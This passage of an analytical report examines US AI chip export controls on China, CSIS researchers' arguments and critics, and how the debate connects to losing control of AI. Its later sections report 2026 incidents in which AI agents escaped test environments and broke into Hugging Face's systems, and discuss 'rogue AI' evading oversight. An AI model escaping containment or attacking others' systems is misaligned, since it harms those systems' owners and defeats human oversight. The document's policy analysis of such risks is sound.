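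In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very small. On November 19 the committee published licensing figures, reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Tencent's share was 150,000, twice the limit reported in May.

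The committee named four buyers that are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 rule, called that share "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centers. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, for the quarter ending October 25. Allen told the Senate that leading AI chips cost $25,000 to $60,000 each. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy 40,000 to 96,000 chips.

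Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Even at $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted them all in that quarter's sales. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. Reuters found that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, which suggests total deliveries in the tens of thousands.

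On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The administration had hoped the H200 would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, but the Chinese government let in too few to show whether it would.

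### How Allen read DeepSeek

The dispute over whether the controls work had already intensified in January 2025, when the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to some of the best American models of mid-2024. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or that developers no longer needed so many advanced chips.

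Allen agreed in his March report that the 2022 controls had been badly designed, but not that chips had become less important. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model it released the month before R1, on Nvidia's H800. It gave a cost that matches the following calculation:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

This covers only the final training run. It excludes the hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips and running the finished model for users.

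DeepSeek could buy H800s legally because the 2022 rule did not cover chips with slower connections. Government sources told Allen that officials missed this because they expected Nvidia to need years to design a new chip for China, leaving Chinese customers with a 2017 model in the meantime. They did not know that Nvidia could turn a finished A100 into an A800 by blowing tiny fuses on it to slow its connections. Former officials said the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not fix it until October 2023.

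DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. DeepSeek's success therefore reveals little about what a Chinese lab can do without good American chips and more about how slowly Washington acted.

Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the restrictions had spurred Chinese innovation by forcing companies to use chips more efficiently. Allen conceded that they had steered DeepSeek toward methods suited to the H800's slow connections, but gave three reasons why they had not helped China overall:

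- American and Chinese companies were already trying to make AI more efficient, and DeepSeek's gains were in line with earlier trends.
- Chinese labs might have been further ahead with more chips. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users for a time, which Allen attributed to a shortage of computing power, although the company blamed cyberattacks.
- Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so any it sold to China would have come at the expense of other customers, mostly American ones.

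The third reason depends on a continuing shortage, which apparently still existed in November 2026. Kress said Nvidia had such a backlog of orders for its newest chips that the new rule on rented computing would not reduce its revenue. The second reason cannot be proved, because nobody can observe how China would have progressed without controls, but it identifies the right comparison. Chinese progress after 2022 is evidence that controls failed only if China would have progressed no faster without them.

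Two researchers interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* in February 2026 supported Allen's view of efficiency. Martijn Rasser, by then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, said that efficiency cannot replace computing power for training the most advanced models. James Sanders of CNAS added that reaching any given level of ability takes less computing power over time. A chip ban can therefore keep China from being first, but China will probably reach the same level later with fewer chips.

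Allen thought American companies could be at most "a year or two" ahead, even with very strict controls. He also worried that Chinese companies could copy American models. Responses from DeepSeek's early models sometimes identified the model as ChatGPT, which he took as strong evidence that the company had trained them on OpenAI's outputs. Since software secrets are hard to protect, he thought chips and data centers were the more lasting advantage.

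### The case Allen made to the Senate

On December 2, 2025, six days before Trump's H200 announcement, Allen gave the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee his fullest defense of the controls. He did not discuss the H200, but he spent much of his statement arguing that selling more to China would not make it less eager to replace American technology.

Allen started with computing power, which he considered the largest American advantage. Five American companies expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, compared with $326 billion in today's money for the entire Apollo program from 1960 to 1973. He thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that without Biden's controls the first group of a million connected AI chips would be in China.

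Allen supported this with statements by Chinese executives. Wang Qi, a vice president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the shortage of graphics chips and computing resources was the most severe problem. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Liang also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Allen took this to refer to the H800's disadvantage against the H100.

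These executives had little reason to flatter Washington, though companies that want government help may exaggerate a shortage. China also has a great deal of unused computing power. Allen's March report suggests how Chinese developers can lack large clusters of good chips while other chips sit idle. Much of the idle capacity is in small and medium-sized data centers, and Huawei's chips often go unused because too little software works with them.

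SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018 but never received it. Allen said the company had been stuck at 7 nm for years, and he thought Chinese factories might have been close to the world's best if they had had EUV.

He also argued that Huawei had been a serious rival to Nvidia before the controls. Huawei released a 7 nm phone chip weeks after Apple in 2018 and a 7 nm AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia's A100, both made by TSMC. The Chinese government was also ordering its agencies to replace foreign technology within three years. In 2020, the Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. This history is a good answer to the claim that American controls created Huawei's AI business.

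The rest of his argument concerned self-reliance. China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them without American controls. In electric cars, Tesla helped build up its competitors. More than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory came from China, its suppliers now sell to rival carmakers, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly went to work for those rivals.

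Allen concluded that China's progress depends mainly on how complex a product is and what its market looks like. For example, the Chinese company Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips, but China has progressed much further in the simpler solar business. The research firm Bernstein had predicted in 2024 that China would beat its national targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials.

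The examples show that China will try to take over an industry without American controls to motivate it, but controls could still add to its effort. Until 2022 Nvidia could sell its best AI chips to China, and Chinese companies chose them over domestic ones. But the 2020 controls on Huawei had removed Nvidia's strongest Chinese competitor, so Nvidia's dominance is not clear evidence of what happens without controls.

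Allen himself warned against drawing conclusions from a few examples, and said that controls had sometimes helped Chinese firms and sometimes hindered them.

### Wanting self-reliance and achieving it

Allen accepted that American policy had made China more determined. In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Xi Jinping used the episode to justify greater self-reliance. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, YMTC began its 800-person campaign to drop American suppliers.

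Allen said YMTC was acting on fear of future controls. This somewhat weakens his argument, because the fear came from what Washington had already done to ZTE. But it also weakens the case for relaxing one control at a time, because a Chinese company that expects Washington to change its mind again has good reason to keep looking for Chinese suppliers even while it can buy American products.

His defense depends on the distinction between increasing China's desire for self-reliance, which he said controls had done, and speeding up its success, "which depends upon more than just desire." CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues against controls, but one of its examples illustrates this distinction. In the early 2000s, Washington tried to keep China two generations behind in computer processors, which the essay says inspired China to try harder to build its own chip industry. Yet two decades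 later, China still depended on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips and machines.

Effort does matter when a product is simple enough for money and persistence to overcome the difficulties. By 2025, Chinese toolmakers were quickly gaining share in their home market, but China had no proven substitute for ASML's EUV machines. Controls on etching machines for older chips are therefore more likely to backfire than controls on EUV machines. Allen's argument that complexity matters most supports strict controls on the products that are hardest to make more than it supports restricting everything.

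### Submarines and chips

Allen argued that lost sales alone are a poor reason to oppose controls, using nuclear submarines as an example. If the United States let China buy as many American submarines as it wanted, he said, American shipyards would earn more and Chinese shipyards would lose orders. But China would copy the submarines and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would never trust Washington to go on selling to it. He added that nobody thinks American officials are fools for refusing to sell them.

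Allen first used the comparison for chipmaking equipment. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) reported it in connection with his study of toolmakers' sales. His Senate statement extended the discussion to AI chips, but the corresponding passage in CSIS's web version of the testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, refers only to equipment.

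It applies better to chipmaking equipment than to AI chips. A company that buys a chipmaking machine can take it apart, and the seller's engineers show its staff how to use it. Allen's sources told him that before October 2022, suppliers sometimes researched advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese customers. A company that buys an AI chip can study the design but still needs a factory that can make the chip.

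Submarines and AI chips also have different markets. The Chinese navy is the only customer for Chinese nuclear submarines, and the government can pay for them whether or not it also buys American ones. AI chips have many private buyers, whose choices determine whether Huawei earns enough to improve its chips and whether programmers write software for them. Allen made this point himself in 2022, when he agreed that Nvidia's sales were holding back Chinese competitors.

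The comparison also assumes that AI chips are too dangerous to sell. The United States would refuse to sell China nuclear submarines even if the sales ruined every Chinese shipyard, because of what the submarines could do in a war. Someone who thinks H200s mostly run shopping sites and chatbots will reject the comparison.

When the US offered H200 chips to China, Chinese companies wanted them, as Allen would have expected, but their government kept most of them out to help Chinese suppliers. This supports his view that Beijing would not give up its aims in return for better American products. The evidence is only partial, because the offer came after seven years of American restrictions and Beijing might have acted differently without them.

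Allen concluded that Washington should stop trying to change China's goals and instead make achieving them "as expensive and complicated as possible." Under that standard, a control can succeed even if China eventually makes the product itself.

### Disagreement inside CSIS

CSIS's program on American innovation was less hopeful. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published on April 14, 2025, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell called the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They agreed that keeping the most advanced technology from China made sense and, like Allen, thought equipment controls were easier to enforce than chip controls.

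They argued that the controls had led the Chinese government to spend much more on research. It had mostly funded chip factories, assuming the factories could keep buying Western technology. China was publishing twice as many papers on chip design and production as the United States. If Chinese products became "nearly as good", Chinese companies could win customers and use the revenue to improve further.

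This argument is stronger than the general claim that controls make China try harder, because it identifies a policy change that observers can check. But some of the evidence is weak. Research papers don't show that China can manufacture chips, and two of the cited breakthroughs, a very thin transistor and a chip made with carbon nanotubes, were university results. Another cited example of innovation without the best technology is DeepSeek's R1, but the lab had thousands of good American chips.

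The three authors also rejected comparisons with the Cold War. The technology the West withheld from the Soviet Union was usually bulky and changed slowly, and the two sides traded little. Chips are small and change quickly, and China is deeply involved in the companies' supply chains.

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (September 2026), Wessner still accepted that controls can delay China but argued that they cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wanted targeted restrictions combined with sustained investment in American innovation.

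Allen's position was closer to this than his Senate testimony might suggest. He had written in March 2025 that controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". He and Wessner differed over how valuable the delay was. Allen thought the delay might let American companies build much more advanced AI first. Wessner and his colleagues wanted the government to use the time to strengthen the American chip industry, but feared it would rely on the controls instead.

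### ITIF's case against the controls

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations, went further in June. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, by its president, Daniel Castro (2026), argued that the controls should be judged by whether they preserve the American lead, and that "delays are not the same as strategic success". Chinese companies cannot plan around chips that the next administration might ban, so many have chosen suppliers they can rely on.

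Castro thought Huawei had gained the most. Without Nvidia as a competitor, it could sell more chips and spend more on research, while Chinese developers adapted their software to its products. He also noted that new Chinese AI models had overtaken those from any other country in downloads in the year after R1, and that Chinese agencies sometimes opposed a return to American suppliers even after Washington eased its rules.

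Allen's account explains well why Nvidia lost customers. It is less persuasive on how much Huawei's own abilities have improved, because he gives no production figures and does not say how much foreign help Huawei received. Government officials told Allen that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than 2 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, from TSMC. Industry sources said Huawei had also stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year's production.

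SMIC also got foreign equipment through other Chinese companies. Allen's sources said two of them, SiEn and Pensun, had told American suppliers that they would make only older chips, then sold some of the machines to SMIC in late 2024 and early 2025. If these accounts are right, part of what looks like Chinese self-reliance resulted from a failure of American enforcement. That would be a reason to enforce the controls better, although Castro could fairly reply that controls this easy to evade are a poor basis for a strategy.

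### Chinese output and the computing gap

Allen's March 2025 report gives a rough idea of how many AI chips China might make itself. His sources said SMIC was processing 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and hoped to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B, and about 20 percent of them work. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about 75 percent of the finished chips survive packaging. If SMIC used all its planned capacity for the 910C, it could make:

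50,000 × 80 × 0.2 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 300,000 chips a month, or 3.6 million a year

The true number would be lower because SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips, and because the calculation assumes that Huawei has enough memory. However, the Financial Times reported a yield of 40 percent, which would double the result, though Allen's sources disputed that figure. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running finished models but is unattractive for training new ones.

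Chinese companies are also looking for designs that depend less on technology the US withholds. In July 2026 the start-up Dongfang Suanxin said it was ready to mass-produce a 14 nm AI chip that could match the H200 without high-bandwidth memory, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *엔비디아 H200 중국 출하 시작…미 정부 “매우 적은 양”*.

A December 2026 Rhodium Group report compares all the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad, at different levels of Chinese chip output. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

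| American computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For any given level of Chinese output, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But critics mainly argue that strict controls raise Chinese output. If Chinese output grew quickly under strict enforcement but slowly under looser rules, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold either way. Rhodium's figures do not show whether controls raise Chinese output, and the company thinks Washington will probably follow neither scenario consistently.

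### What would settle the dispute

Both accounts predict that Chinese companies will buy more Chinese chips and that Beijing will spend more on making them, so neither trend can show which account is right. Allen expects that even after years of heavy spending, China will struggle to make the hardest products, while Castro expects it to develop a complete industry that no longer needs American technology. The most useful evidence would be SMIC's progress beyond 7 nm, its yield on large AI chips, and how much of its production still relies on foreign machines, parts and memory.

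In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that his network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies would make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Reaching that target only in older chips would not contradict Allen, but reaching it in advanced chips, with Chinese equipment, would be strong evidence for the critics.

Beijing could provide another test by letting in large numbers of H200s. If Chinese companies then bought fewer Ascend chips and Huawei cut its research, Nvidia's argument would look much stronger. If the government instead kept Huawei's orders and funding steady, Allen would be right that American sales do little to weaken China's effort. It would also help to compare chip products that BIS restricted with similar ones it didn't, starting before 2018, when the action against ZTE first gave Chinese companies reason to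 worry.

Even with good evidence on these points, people would still disagree about which time period matters. In Rhodium's strict scenario with fast Chinese growth, the United States has a twelvefold lead in 2027 and a fivefold lead in 2030. Someone who expects the next two or three years to decide who leads in AI would call that a success, while someone concerned with who will sell the world's chips in 2035 could reasonably call it a failure.

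## Loss of control in the center's writing

Some supporters of chip controls worry more about AI that nobody can control than about China's army. They want to hold China back so that American companies can be careful without falling behind. Allen defended the controls on other grounds. He and his colleagues also wrote about AI safety, but their main texts seldom connected it with chips.

### Reasons in the chip papers and testimony

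In CSIS's October 2022 paper, Allen wrote that leaders in Washington and Beijing both saw AI as critical to military and economic power. He also listed Chinese conduct that he thought had exhausted American patience: corporate espionage, forced technology transfer, barriers to foreign companies, export control violations, atrocities in Xinjiang, the undermining of democracy in Hong Kong, AI surveillance projects and lethal autonomous weapons.

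Only the last two concern AI, and both are worries about what the Chinese state does with AI systems that work. An autonomous weapon could also escape its operators' control, but Allen did not discuss how one might fail.

The false warning of an American attack that Allen described in his April 2023 testimony comes closer to AI safety. But the danger there is error rather than loss of control, because Chinese officers could still switch the system off and the harm would come from their believing the warning.

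By September 2023, Allen was describing the controls in more military terms. In *The Post-October 7 World*, a foreword to a collection of allied views, Allen (2023) wrote that they were meant to choke off China's access to the future of "military" AI. His 2022 title had used almost the same phrase without "military." He may have added the word for allied readers, whose export laws deal mostly with weapons and military uses.

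After DeepSeek released R1, Allen told the House Science, Space and Technology Committee that the restrictions had blunted China's progress on advanced models and would continue to, according to CyberScoop. He asked the members to consider where China's industry might be if American policy had been different. His reason was again China's position relative to the United States.

Allen's December 2025 Senate testimony began with a forecast shared by many people who worry about loss of control. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expected AI to have all human cognitive abilities in perhaps five to ten years and to bring a change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Allen used the forecast to explain why American companies were investing so much, saying that leading such a revolution was reward enough. He did not ask whether people could control the systems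 that brought it about.

His second economic argument to the senators was that the equipment controls had helped keep the United States and its allies from depending on China for the most advanced chips, including those for AI. He also told them he had spent ten years working on AI's implications for geopolitics and national security, with special emphasis on China. During that time, he and Taniel Chan wrote a 2017 report for Harvard's Belfer Center.

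In the notes to the Senate's copy of the statement, Allen (2025) cited five of his earlier papers as criticism of how Washington had carried out its strategy. They cover Huawei's phone, the toolmakers' sales, the December 2024 rules, DeepSeek and allied law. Papers like these are mostly about whether a rule worked, and an author can judge that without saying much about why the government wanted the rule. The October 2022 paper and the December 2025 testimony contain no loss-of-control argument, but the five papers published between them might.

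### Michael Frank on extinction and "rogue AI"

Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the center, dealt with the worst outcomes directly. He wrote CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* in July 2023, after hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent figures had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He thought Congress should start with that risk, for three reasons:

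- Both parties took it seriously, and their agreement might not survive if Congress started with more divisive issues.
- Even a small chance of extinction deserves attention. NASA had been spending $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids.
- A government that starts with the worst harms is less likely to regulate everything else too heavily.

Frank admitted that there were few mature ideas for reducing the risk. He suggested that Congress require AI companies above a certain size to appoint a chief safety officer. He also suggested certifying people who work on the most advanced systems, similar to the certification of aerospace manufacturers and the safety levels set for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As an example of a technical safeguard, he cited Microsoft's limit on the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, which tended to give its strangest answers late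 in long exchanges.

These measures are modest given the risk of extinction. Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations because it still controlled Bing. A safety officer might stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, but Frank did not explain what would help once a company had lost control of one. He also worried about slowing the technology too much, and he thought obsessing over risk was as bad a mistake as failing to regulate.

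Frank's essay includes one proposal about China, the last of three "quick wins" he said federal agencies could achieve with existing powers. He proposed that the Commerce Department ban organizations from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from using American language models, including open-source ones. The other two were disclosure of AI-generated content in campaign advertising and disclosures by the makers of large language models.

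He gave no reason for this ban and did not tie it to existential risk. He listed it under regulation of particular sectors, separately from his proposals on extinction. The countries he named suggest that he was thinking of misuse. The ban would also do little about loss of control in China, because a Chinese company could still build its own system and lose control of it. BIS later imposed a related restriction on exports of some model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since withdrawn.

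Frank returned to the subject in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, after Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He sorted the summit's discussions into misuse, unexpected abilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI on society. He described rogue AI as highly advanced systems that act outside the oversight their developers intended, perhaps because they have formed their own goals. He wrote that losing control of such systems was a prominent scenario.

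He explained the technical problem using a blog post by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Developers commonly control a model's behavior by having people rate its answers and training it toward the ones people prefer. Leike and Sutskever expected this to stop working once models became more capable than the people rating them, and they knew of no other way to steer a much more intelligent system. They hoped to find one by 2027.

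The delegates were calmer and considered existing systems "relatively easily controlled", though they agreed to define which decisions people should not hand to an AI system. Frank reported their view without saying whether he agreed.

Frank discussed China in a different part of his account, under misuse. The summit's discussion of cybersecurity seemed to cover only criminals and other non-state groups, whereas many people in Washington worried about Chinese theft of AI companies' secrets. He added that Britain had invited China to get beyond rivalry and could hardly let the meeting turn into an argument between rivals. He treated rogue AI, by contrast, as a technical problem that could arise anywhere.

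He also noted that delegates distrusted open models because nobody can withdraw them after discovering a dangerous ability. The same problem weakens his own July proposal to ban Chinese use of open-source American models, since a ban would be very hard to enforce once anyone could copy the models.

### Allen and the US AI Safety Institute

On July 31, 2024, Allen interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models and published voluntary guidance. They discussed misuse at greater length than any other danger, according to the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The institute had just released draft guidance on preventing people from using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, attack computers or create deceptive images.

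Allen said he had once spent months learning to program a game, and that a commercial language model had recently written it at once from his description. Someone who wanted to attack computers but lacked the skill might get the same help.

Kelly mentioned a problem closer to loss of control, saying that even some developers could not explain why their models produced certain answers and were still being surprised by new abilities. She presented this as an obstacle to setting safety standards, then turned to the difficulty of coordinating companies and governments.

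Allen asked Kelly what she would say to people who thought safety required slowing down, and mentioned an open letter that had called for a pause in AI research. Kelly answered that safety creates trust, which leads more people to use AI and so encourages innovation. Allen agreed, saying that few people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames.

The comparison works for faults that customers notice and can avoid by choosing another product. It works less well for loss of control, which could harm people who never bought the system. A company might also keep gaining customers until it lost control, so their choices would give it little warning.

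Allen wanted understanding of AI safety to improve as fast as the technology. That could mean speeding up safety research or slowing AI development, and he and Kelly talked about speeding up the research.

The conversation came nearest to chip controls when it turned to reporting rules. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and about their safety tests. Kelly said that most models on the market had used up to about 10²⁵. At an H800's full speed of 989 trillion operations per second, training a model at the threshold would take:

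10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 28 million chip-hours

With 10,000 chips, that takes about 117 days, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A government that knows who has large numbers of chips can use that knowledge to hold back a foreign rival or monitor its own companies.

BIS, which also enforces the chip controls, was writing the reporting rule. Allen asked Kelly why her institute was not writing it instead, and she explained that BIS had the legal authority. Neither mentioned the chip controls in that exchange.

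Kelly warned against relying only on computing power, because smaller and more efficient models were often outperforming larger ones on scientific tests. Efficient methods also weaken chip controls, because they need less computing power.

Allen and Kelly also discussed a new international network of AI safety institutes, on which the center published a report that year. Ten countries and the European Union had agreed to the network in Seoul in May 2024. Allen mainly wanted its members to measure safety the same way. He said that Europe might require a score of ten and the United States only five, but that a ten should mean the same thing in both places, or American companies would need a different compliance department for each market. He also wanted the United States to lead the work.

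Kelly described the network as a place for technical discussion among "trusted allies and partners". Britain had invited China to the Bletchley Park summit, but the network was a narrower group, so it was a less likely place to discuss loss of control with Beijing.

### Slowing down at home by holding China back

Allen's chip papers do not link export controls to AI safety, but others have made that link. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepted the objection that China would overtake American companies if the United States slowed them by law. He proposed first widening the American lead with something like export controls. A country two years ahead could then use six months of its lead to make its systems safe and still be a year and a half ahead. He said the plan might prove futile.

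Amodei was more insistent by September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named losing control of AI systems among the main risks and called for slower progress so that work on preventing those risks could keep up. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centers abroad.

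The strongest version of this reasoning concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Rhodium Group attributes the argument to Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls. It has three steps:

1. AI that could build its successors without human help would be so powerful and dangerous that governments should limit how fast companies approach it.
2. If only the United States accepted a limit, China could take the lead.
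3. The United States can therefore limit itself only if China is slowed at the same time, which requires the strictest possible controls.

The second step depends on how far behind China is and how it keeps up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a six-month American pause would use up nearly all of that lead. Amodei's example, however, assumed a two-year lead.

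However, the article argues that Chinese companies would not keep up their present pace. They learn from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. The article estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to learn from during that time, and the gap might hardly change.

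A limit on computing power would also set companies back less than it seems, because each step forward in AI takes several times as much computing as the one before. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall back by log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China.

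The same arithmetic reduces the benefit of chip controls. If each step takes ten times as much computing power, Rhodium's sevenfold and twelvefold American leads for 2027 equal about 0.85 and 1.08 steps, so strict enforcement would add less than a quarter of a step that year. Rhodium compares whole countries, and a large gap could still matter a great deal to a single Chinese company that can't gather enough chips for one training run. But someone who plays down the harm of slowing American companies on these grounds should also expect less from the controls.

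The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead so that the US has more time to manage risks and a stronger position in international negotiations. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks. One can therefore support controls for safety reasons without supporting a slowdown.

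Time helps only if companies use it well. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. None of these conditions depends on China. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He also insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A lead of six or seven months over Chinese companies would cover only two or three such waits unless those companies also lost time.

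Similarly, according to the program notes for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, an American lead in computing power "buys the U.S. time, not safety".

Allen and Amodei could support the same rule but disagree about what American companies should do with the months it gained them. Allen valued that time because the companies might use it to pull further ahead, whereas Amodei wanted them to use part of the lead to go more slowly.

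### Whether holding China back makes the race worse

Critics reply that trying to stay ahead is part of the danger. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a shift in 2021 and 2022, when people who had worried about misuse of advanced AI in general began to worry about China in particular. Washington then tried to help American companies reach artificial general intelligence first while slowing China down, starting with the October 2022 controls. On this view, the controls were part of a race that nobody would win.

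Chip controls could make AI development less safe. A government that withholds chips in order to win gives its own companies a reason to hurry and an argument against regulation. It also gives the country it is holding back a reason to hurry and to hide what it builds. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He told ChinaTalk that a close contest leads to racing, but he thinks a large American lead would reduce the pressure to race. His critics think that pressure comes from trying to get such a lead.

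American companies would be racing even without the controls, though, because they compete with one another for customers. Amodei himself blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. The controls probably have more effect on the political argument, since an American official who has told Congress for years that the country must beat China will find it harder to ask for limits on the pace of AI development at home.

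The older dispute over Chinese self-reliance also matters more to someone who wants the United States to use the delay from export controls to slow its own AI development. Rhodium reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see recursive self-improvement as an ordinary stage of progress and oppose stricter controls. If they are right that controls speed up China's self-reliance, the United States could slow down while China does not.

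The effect on safety talks is harder to judge. China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's September essay within two days, and according to Stan's headline, the ministry saw it as a Cold War script. A Chinese official who reads American calls for both caution and a chip ban can easily suspect that the caution is a pretext. That suspicion might make an agreement on loss of control harder to reach, even though such an agreement would protect both countries.

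But Chinese reluctance predates the chip controls. Allen reported in 2023 that the Chinese military had twice refused to discuss military AI, probably while he worked at the Pentagon, and so before October 2022. Earlier restrictions, such as those on ZTE and Huawei, may still have contributed. Fist and colleagues expect a longer American lead to help in negotiations, which is plausible if China wants the controls relaxed and Washington is willing to relax them in exchange for something. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody knows how the talks would have gone without the controls.

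Allen answered the objection about self-reliance at length, but in the October 2022 paper and the December 2025 testimony he did not discuss whether the controls make AI more dangerous by encouraging haste. He also did not say that they make it safer by giving American companies time.

### The center after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The announcement of the center's event *AI Agent Containment Failures* called the attack the first of its kind and said that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported similar incidents within about a month.

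These incidents meet half of the definition of loss of control. The agents went beyond the limits people had set, but leaving a test environment does not by itself mean that no one could stop them. Even so, the incidents make the Bletchley delegates' description of AI systems as "relatively easily controlled" seem out of date.

The center responded on August 24 with Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026), which argued that the Hugging Face attack had exposed deep flaws in leading AI companies' cybersecurity practices and in government oversight of AI. A summary by a Mexican university's Observatorio Global UDLAP, also titled *Out of Bounds*, calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing and stricter evaluation requirements, but does not make clear how many of these recommendations are Mehta's.

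On the same day, he moderated a panel that the center held with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). According to LawAI, the two-hour event included a speech by Representative Suhas Subramanyam and a Hugging Face manager's technical account of the attack. The panelists were Helen Toner, the head of CSET, where much of the thinking behind the 2022 chip rule began; Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI; and Matt Pearl, who runs the CSIS program that Allen's project belonged to in 2022.

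The panel discussed U.S.-China competition for about three and a half minutes of a nearly hour-long recording (40:50 to 44:25), according to the center's podcast page, CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. The page also recommends a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and an OpenAI announcement on pacing the development of models with dangerous cyber abilities, so listeners could easily find the case for slowing down.

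This is the clearest occasion on which the center put competition with China and control of AI on the same agenda. The center hosted guests from three other organizations or programs, and the topic headings do not show which side anyone took. The listed topics do not include chips. Most concern what Washington could require of American companies or offer them, such as reporting rules, liability for crimes that AI agents commit, and legal protection for companies that take safety measures.

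## Why chip controls took so large a share of the center's work

The center's publication lists contain much more on AI regulation and military AI than on chip controls. Allen, who led the center, is best known for his writing on chip controls, and they stand out in his own long papers and his statements to Congress.

### Counting the publications

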